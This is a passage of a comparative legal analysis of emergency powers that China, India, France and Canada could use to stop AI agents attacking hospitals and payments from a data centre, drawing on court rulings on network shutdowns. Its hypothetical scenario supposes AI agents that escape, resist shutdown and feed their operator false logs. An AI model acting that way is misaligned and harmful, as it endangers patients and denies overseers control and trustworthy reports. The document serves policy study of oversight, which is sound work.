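China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, gives authorities a more drastic power. They may temporarily restrict network communications in a specified area if necessary to protect national security and public order and to handle a major public security incident. The State Council must decide on or approve any restriction, so a mayor or provincial governor cannot impose one alone.

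The law does not limit how long a restriction can last or how large an area it can cover, and it does not require court approval. The government's past conduct suggests that "temporary" restrictions could last a long time. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, before this law existed, the government cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months.

The power applies to public security incidents, but the national plan classifies cyber incidents as accidents. Before using it, the State Council would have to treat the AI attack as a threat to public security. That would be easy if payments had failed, but harder if an agent had only stolen data.

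For most AI incidents, another part of the same law would be more useful to officials. After a cyber security incident, they can require network operators to take technical and other necessary measures to stop the harm from spreading. "Network operator" covers anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, which includes data centres and most AI companies. This power could support an order for a data centre to disconnect one tenant.

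Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 left the power over network communications in place and made three changes that matter more for AI:

- A new article supports AI research and computing infrastructure. It also promises stronger risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, as National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) notes.
- The maximum fine for failing to protect critical information infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest consequences. For other network operators it rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan.
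- The law now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cyber security, not just attacks on critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, authorities can impose sanctions such as freezing assets, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

The AI article states policy and gives officials no new power to stop a model. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some legislators, local governments and members of the public wanted the law to support AI innovation as well as risk prevention.

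### Reporting deadlines and "one-click control"

Chinese reporting deadlines are short. Under the Cyberspace Administration's rules, in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report all but the least serious incidents. Most other network operators have four hours. Britain's draft Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give data centres 24 hours to make a first notification.

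But an operator may not notice what a tenant's agents are doing, so the first report would probably come from a hospital. Officials would learn about the damage from that report, but not where the agents were running.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national computer emergency team updated in September 2025, also calls for an emergency shut-off. To counter loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. But the framework is not binding, so regulators don't have to check that the switch exists and companies don't have to practise using it, whereas British data centre operators would have to under NC12.

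### A proposal to prepare before the emergency

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues that first appeared in 2025, proposes making some of this preparation compulsory. It starts from the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention, warning, response and recovery.

Their main proposal, which concerns the first two phases, is that China require developers to adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Chinese regulators already require developers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment. Under the proposal, regulators would approve a registration only if the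 developer also had a safety policy and the model had undergone tests for catastrophic risks.

For the later phases, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies restrict public and internal access to a dangerous model, and that computing providers cut off the hardware an escaped model needs to spread. Experts vetted in advance could help. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and companies and agencies would rehearse similar incidents.

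The paper finds several gaps in the existing rules. The main security standard covers 31 risks, but these mostly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability rather than catastrophes. An early draft of the standard did mention AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons. The documents that discuss loss of control are not binding, and the legislature has not yet passed a law devoted to AI. Three Chinese companies voluntarily promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so.

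Registration may also miss an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, because the rules apply to services for the public. The proposal would only partly fix this.

The authors acknowledge that safety policies depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word, and may not help against risks that nobody foresaw. They also say they are more interested in "fire-resistant building codes" than in fire escapes. Their proposal therefore adds little to the government's already broad power to stop a running system. It might help more by publishing thresholds, which would give companies some idea of when officials were likely to intervene.

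### How officials handled OpenClaw

In early 2026 the open-source AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators moved swiftly to restrict its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues.

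The response to OpenClaw is the best recent example of how China might respond to a risky agent. Officials acted before any known catastrophe, apparently through ordinary instructions to bodies the state already controls. That is a real advantage because the state owns the largest banks and most major hospitals. But OpenClaw was not resisting anyone, so the episode does not show whether officials could stop an agent that resisted.

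### Fast orders and weak review

The case for the Chinese system is that it leaves officials much less to settle during a crisis. They know which agency leads on a cyber incident, and one law gives them authority over information, equipment and buildings. American officials would have to argue about whether a data centre counts as a wire communications facility, or whether using a chatbot counts as an export.

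The Emergency Response Law contains checks on officials. Measures must match the nature, severity and scope of the harm, and officials with several options must choose one that does less damage to others' rights. They must state how long they expect a response to last and end it once the threat is under control. Owners of requisitioned property are entitled to fair compensation. Governments must file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level and report to it afterwards.

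China has no independent body likely to enforce these rules. Officials must file their orders but do not need approval for them, and the law has no equivalent of the British rule that emergency regulations lapse without a vote. A company can in principle sue the government, but the Communist Party leads both the courts and the emergency response. A data centre owner who thought officials had closed the whole site unnecessarily would have little hope of a quick ruling against them. Indian and French courts, by contrast, have reviewed network shutdowns.

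Companies also cannot always tell what would trigger an order. The Cyberspace Administration has published grades for cyber incidents, but the State Council's power to restrict communications applies to public security incidents, and the national plan leaves their grading to separate rules.

Weak review can also slow a response, because a central command depends on people below it to report bad news. The 2024 revision increased penalties for authorities that respond poorly but also tightened control of media reporting on emergencies, according to Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024). The law forbids officials to delay or conceal reports, and punishes people who knowingly spread false information about an emergency. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer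 who suspected that a model had escaped might reasonably fear similar treatment, yet the engineer's warning would be most useful to the government before anyone could prove the suspicion.

The Chinese system is probably better than most at carrying out a shutdown, but worse at finding out whether the shutdown was the right decision. Its speed may help a lot in an obvious attack on hospitals. In an ambiguous incident, a government that few people can contradict could easily close the wrong site or ignore the one responsible.

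### The test incident under Chinese law

Suppose the data centre is in Guizhou, which has a large cluster of them, and its AI agents are disrupting hospitals and payments in several provinces. The State Council would probably set up a national command, with the Cyberspace Administration in a leading role.

Officials could use Article 83 of the Emergency Response Law to find out what was running. It lets them demand information needed for the response from any person or organisation, unless another law provides otherwise. They could question the operator, the tenant and the developer together, without checking whether each belonged to a regulated sector. They must keep the answers confidential and protect the secrecy of communications.

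Officials could isolate the agents by forbidding the operator to run the tenant's machines. They have a duty to choose the less damaging measure, which favours this over closing the site. The formal penalties for disobeying are mild unless the consequences are serious, but few Chinese companies would risk a dispute with their regulator.

If isolation failed, officials could close the building. Chinese law deals with backup generators better than the American electricity powers do, because the power to ban the use of equipment covers generators, and in a public security incident officials can also control the site's fuel. But the national plan doesn't ensure that officials would know which hospitals relied on the site.

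In variant A, where the system runs abroad, the government could block the traffic. It already filters internet connections with other countries, so it has more practice at this than most governments. The block might fail if the agents had already taken over machines inside China. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, officials could also freeze a foreign operator's assets in China, though this would not stop the agents if the operator had lost control of them.

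In variant B, copies of an open-weight model run on many private machines. Officials could tell state bodies to remove the software, as they did with OpenClaw, and order Chinese websites to stop offering it for download, but they could not easily find every copy in private homes and offices. The State Council could restrict communications across the affected area, but most people in China pay by phone, so cutting the network would stop the payments the State Council was trying to protect.

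## India, France and Canada: how courts judge emergency orders

China's State Council can restrict a region's communications with little risk that a judge will overrule it. In India, France and Canada, judges have found serious faults in emergency orders. India's orders shut down phones and the internet, France's blocked a social network, and Canada's froze protesters' bank accounts. None of these cases involved AI, but courts would probably apply the same tests if one of these governments switched off an AI system or a data centre.

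### The Kashmir shutdown

On 4 August 2019, Indian authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. The next day the national government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the Kashmir Times, could not publish the paper's edition in Srinagar, the valley's main city. She asked the Supreme Court to restore communications. The government answered that people could use the internet to spread false news, incite violence and buy weapons.

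In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court of India struggled to find out exactly what it was reviewing. The government first claimed that the shutdown orders were privileged. It later dropped the claim but produced only samples, saying there were many orders and they changed daily. The court rejected this excuse.

The court said that before restricting fundamental rights, officials must have a legitimate goal, consider the alternatives, choose the least restrictive measure and have enough evidence to support the decision if someone challenges it. The area and duration of the restriction must match what the emergency requires. The government said it could not block only some websites because an attempt in 2017 had failed. The judges thought that accepting this argument would give the government "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time, and that officials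 should at least have tried to find out whether they could block social media alone.

The court also ruled that officials must publish suspension orders so that people can challenge them, and that they may not suspend the internet indefinitely. A committee of senior officials had to review each suspension at least every seven working days.

The ruling came on 10 January 2020, just over five months after the shutdown began, when the valley was still largely offline. The court quashed none of the orders, partly because the judges had not seen them all and did not know which were still in force. The government thus arguably benefited from its own failure to produce the orders. The court told the authorities to review the orders themselves, and to consider restoring access to hospital services, government websites and limited online banking first. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir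 Internet Restrictions Cases*, criticise the court for announcing sound principles while giving no immediate relief to 12.5 million people during the longest internet shutdown in any democracy.

By May 2020 mobile internet was back, but only at slow 2G speeds. In a follow-up order that month, the Supreme Court of India (2020) again left the decision to a committee of officials. Fast mobile internet returned to the whole territory in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

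### India's suspension rules and whether officials follow them

India has since replaced the 1885 telegraph law behind the Kashmir orders. *Section 20 in The Telecommunications Act, 2023* (Government of India, 2023) lets the national government or a state suspend telecommunication services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. Officials must also consider the suspension "necessary or expedient" for a listed purpose, such as public order or national security. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) add most of the safeguards that the Supreme Court wanted:

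- The national or state home secretary must issue the order. If that is not feasible, an authorised senior official may do so, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.
- Officials must publish the order with reasons, and must first consider whether other reasonable means would work.
- The order must name a clearly defined area, the type of service and a period of no more than 15 days.
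- A review committee must meet within five days and may set the order aside.

The committee is the weakest of these safeguards, because its three members are senior officials of the same government that issued the order. The rules do not require it to meet again or to publish its findings. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* warned at the draft stage that keeping the findings unpublished might contradict the Supreme Court. The rules also do not specify whether officials may issue a new order as soon as the old one expires, so a state could try to extend a shutdown 15 days at a time.

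Compliance has been poor. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that India recorded 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and that most of the state governments responsible did not publish their orders. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2023) found that 11 of 18 states had not published theirs. It also describes how Punjab cut off mobile internet for three days in March 2023 while police searched for one separatist leader.

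The new rules do not seem to have changed much. *Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, reviewed orders from 2025 and 2026 and found that many still cited the 1885 law and the old rules. One, for the district of Bareilly, was issued in October 2025, almost a year after the new rules took effect. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, also found that authorities often order blanket suspensions that exceed their powers. These groups campaign against shutdowns, but anyone can easily check which law an order cites. If officials do not know which rules apply to a power they use dozens of times a year, they might make more mistakes with one they have never used.

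### France: the TikTok block in New Caledonia

Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, while the French Parliament was considering a change to who could vote in the territory's provincial elections. Several people died, and rioters blocked many roads. On 14 May, Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided to block TikTok across the territory, and the local telecoms office helped enforce the block from 15 May. The government also declared a state of emergency, which lasted twelve days. Attal lifted the block on 29 May.

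The French government blocked TikTok under the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, not under the 1955 law that lets the interior minister, during a state of emergency, block online services that incite or glorify terrorism. French judges developed the doctrine during the First World War. It lets officials exceed their normal powers when events of particular gravity disrupt public order, stop the authorities from functioning, or immediately threaten people's health or their access to essential services. Officials may use it only if they cannot deal with the situation under existing rules and the measure is indispensable.

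The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, applied this doctrine on 1 April 2025. It held that a prime minister may temporarily block an online service completely in such circumstances, but only if no technical measure that would restrict rights less is immediately available. The block may last only as long as officials need to find one and put it in place.

Attal's order met some of these conditions. The judges accepted that the riots were grave enough, that violent content was spreading quickly on TikTok, and that a temporary block was justified at first. But Attal had blocked the entire service for as long as the disorder continued, even if a less restrictive measure became possible, such as working with TikTok to disable certain features. The court annulled the order as a disproportionate restriction on free expression more than ten months after Attal made it.

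Critics object that the court let the government block a service without a statute. heise online's *Without a law* points out that neither the government nor the judges found a basis for the block in ordinary law. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that brought one of the challenges, argued that the European Convention on Human Rights allows only restrictions prescribed by law. The court answered that its case law on exceptional circumstances was established well enough to meet this requirement. That answer is hard to reconcile with the requirement's purpose of letting people know in advance what the government may do, since TikTok users in 2023 could not easily have predicted the order from rulings that began in 1918.

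The challengers had also asked for a faster ruling while the block was still in force. According to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, a judge refused on 23 May 2024, finding no evidence that the block had immediate and concrete effects on them. The judge noted that all other social networks were still available. In *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, La Quadrature du Net complains that the judge also relied on the government's assurance that the block would end soon. It also objects that TikTok stayed offline for more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended.

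### Canada: the Emergencies Act and frozen bank accounts

Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace a wartime statute that governments had used to intern people. Under the Act's strict limits, a national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must either endanger Canadians so seriously that a province cannot cope, or threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territory. The Act is also a last resort, available only when the situation "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada".

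The government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, after truckers and their supporters had blocked streets in Ottawa and several border crossings to protest COVID-19 rules. Cabinet declared a public order emergency, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to national security. Cabinet cited a threat of serious violence for a political or ideological purpose.

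According to Law360 Canada's *Division of Powers*, the emergency measures banned certain assemblies, restricted travel, froze assets and compelled the disclosure of financial information. Banks had to stop serving people involved in the banned protests and report them to the police or the intelligence service, and no court order was needed. They froze about 280 accounts. Cabinet ended the emergency after nine days.

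On 23 January 2024, 23 months after the emergency declaration, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. Mosley found that cabinet could not use the Act just because it was convenient or might work better than other tools. Police had cleared some of the border blockades under ordinary law. He also found that the financial order broke the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, partly because it set no objective standard for deciding whose account to freeze. The order could also leave relatives who shared an account without money for household needs.

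The government appealed, but on 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed in *2026 FCA 6* (2026) that the declaration was unlawful and that the measures infringed freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that the decision was unanimous, and that courts in common law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare an emergency.

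On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026). The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", as The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reported.

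That complaint has some merit, since cabinet had to decide in days and the courts have taken years. Unlike the courts, Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry that the Act requires after every emergency, found in 2023 that cabinet had met the threshold, though he said that reasonable people could disagree. But JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) quotes a director of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the challengers, as saying that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break, in exigent circumstances". If the Supreme Court sides with the government, Canadian ministers could act in an AI crisis with less fear that judges would later reject their assessment of the danger.

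### How the tests differ

| | India | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | Public emergency, or in the interest of public safety | Grave events that existing rules cannot deal with | National emergency that no other law can deal with effectively |
| What the measure must satisfy | Least restrictive way to reach a legitimate goal | Indispensable, with no milder technical option immediately available | Important aim, and as little harm to rights as possible |
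| How long it may last | 15 days per order | Until officials can put a milder option in place | 30 days for a public order emergency, unless extended |
| Time from the measure to the first full ruling | 5 months | 10½ months | 23 months |

All three countries require proportionality, but they treat milder alternatives differently. In the Kashmir case, the Indian judges compared two versions of the proportionality test. Under the German version, a measure fails if a milder alternative would be equally effective. The Canadian version, known as the *Oakes* test after a 1986 case, requires the government to impair rights as little as possible. As the Indian judges describe the Canadian version, a measure can fail even if the milder alternative would be less effective. India's own test combines the two versions.

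This difference could matter for a data centre. Suppose engineers think disconnecting one tenant has an 80% chance of stopping an attack and closing the building has a 95% chance. Under the German version, the government could close the building as long as the harm to everyone else was not excessive, because disconnection is not equally effective. Under the Canadian version, the government would have to explain why it had not tried disconnection, even though it was less certain to work. But Canadian courts give governments some room to choose among reasonable options, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

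France's test depends more on timing. A full block that is lawful on the first day can become unlawful by the fifth if engineers have found a way to target the problem. The test suits AI incidents because officials will know little at first and should learn more every hour.

### One AI system or the whole data centre

To stop the AI agents in the test incident, officials in India, France or Canada would first need a legal power that covered it.

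- **India:** The definitions in *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* cover the sending and receiving of any "data stream", so they plausibly include a data centre's internet connection, though probably not the computing inside. Section 20 also allows officials to suspend services to or from particular equipment. They could therefore order internet providers to cut off one building, and perhaps one tenant if it had its own connection.
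- **France:** Failing hospitals would fit the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, since it covers threats to essential services. But prefects, who represent the state locally, can already requisition property and services in an urgent threat to public safety. If that power was enough, the government could not rely on the doctrine.
- **Canada:** Agents with no political aim would not justify a public order emergency. A public welfare emergency, which covers accidents that cause a breakdown in essential services, fits a loss of control better. It lets cabinet requisition property, but the last-resort condition still applies.

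An order to disconnect only the tenant running the agents would be fairly easy to defend in any of these courts. The government would need evidence about only one system, the order would restrict few people's rights, and a challenger would struggle to suggest a milder measure that might work. The tenant could complain about lost business, and the Indian constitution protects the right to trade online as well as offline, but a court would be unlikely to put that ahead of patients' safety.

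Closing the building would also affect every other customer, leaving them in much the same position as the relatives who shared a frozen bank account in Canada, or the people of Punjab who lost mobile internet because of one fugitive. Each could ask why the government had not simply disconnected the tenant. The government would have a strong answer if it had tried that and the agents had kept running from other machines in the building. If it could not tell which machines they were using, that might be enough for the first few hours, but the Indian court's impatience with the "free pass" argument suggests that officials would have to keep looking.

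Officials do not always have to try the narrower order first. If patients were dying and nobody could identify the tenant, the French ruling would support closing the site at once, provided the order required officials to reopen the rest of it as soon as they could separate the agents from everyone else. An order to keep the site closed "until the emergency is over" would repeat Attal's mistake.

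An order aimed at a single AI model can still be broad, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A court might treat an order to withdraw a popular chatbot's model like the TikTok block, or like the American bans on TikTok and WeChat that judges suspended in 2020. The government would have a stronger case if it asked the developer to close the attacker's account, or to turn off the model's ability to act on other computers but leave chat available.

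In variant A, where the agents run abroad, blocking the attacking addresses is easier to justify than blocking a whole foreign cloud service. Variant B, with copies of an open-weight model on many private machines, endangers civil liberties most because officials might be tempted to shut down the internet across a region, as India did in Kashmir. As in China, a shutdown would cut off the payments they were trying to protect.

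### What records a government would need

A data centre operator would probably not have to wait ten months for a court to intervene. The TikTok users were refused a quick ruling because they could not show immediate harm, whereas an operator could point to customers leaving every day. The government might therefore have to defend its order within days. Britain's NC12 would similarly let an operator ask the High Court to vary or cancel enforcement requirements.

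To be ready for that hearing, officials would need to write down, as they made the decision:

- the evidence that this system was causing the harm, and how confident they were
- the narrower options they considered, with an engineer's reasons for rejecting each one
- the other laws they could have used, and why those would not have worked in time
- the machines or accounts the order covers, and who else depends on them
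- when the order ends, what would end it sooner, and the result of each review

Records made at the time are also the best protection against being judged in hindsight, which Canada's government complains about. If a minister closed a site because the operator's engineers said they could not isolate the tenant, a dated note of that advice would help even if the engineers turned out to be wrong, and it would carry much more weight than an explanation written months later. Officials should keep these notes on systems that the agents cannot reach, since an agent that feeds its own operator false logs could also tamper with the government's evidence.

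Some of the evidence, such as details of an unpatched software flaw the agents were exploiting, would have to stay secret for a while. Under the Indian judgment's sensible approach, the government can ask the court to let it withhold or redact particular passages, but it has to justify each request, and the public still gets to see the order itself.
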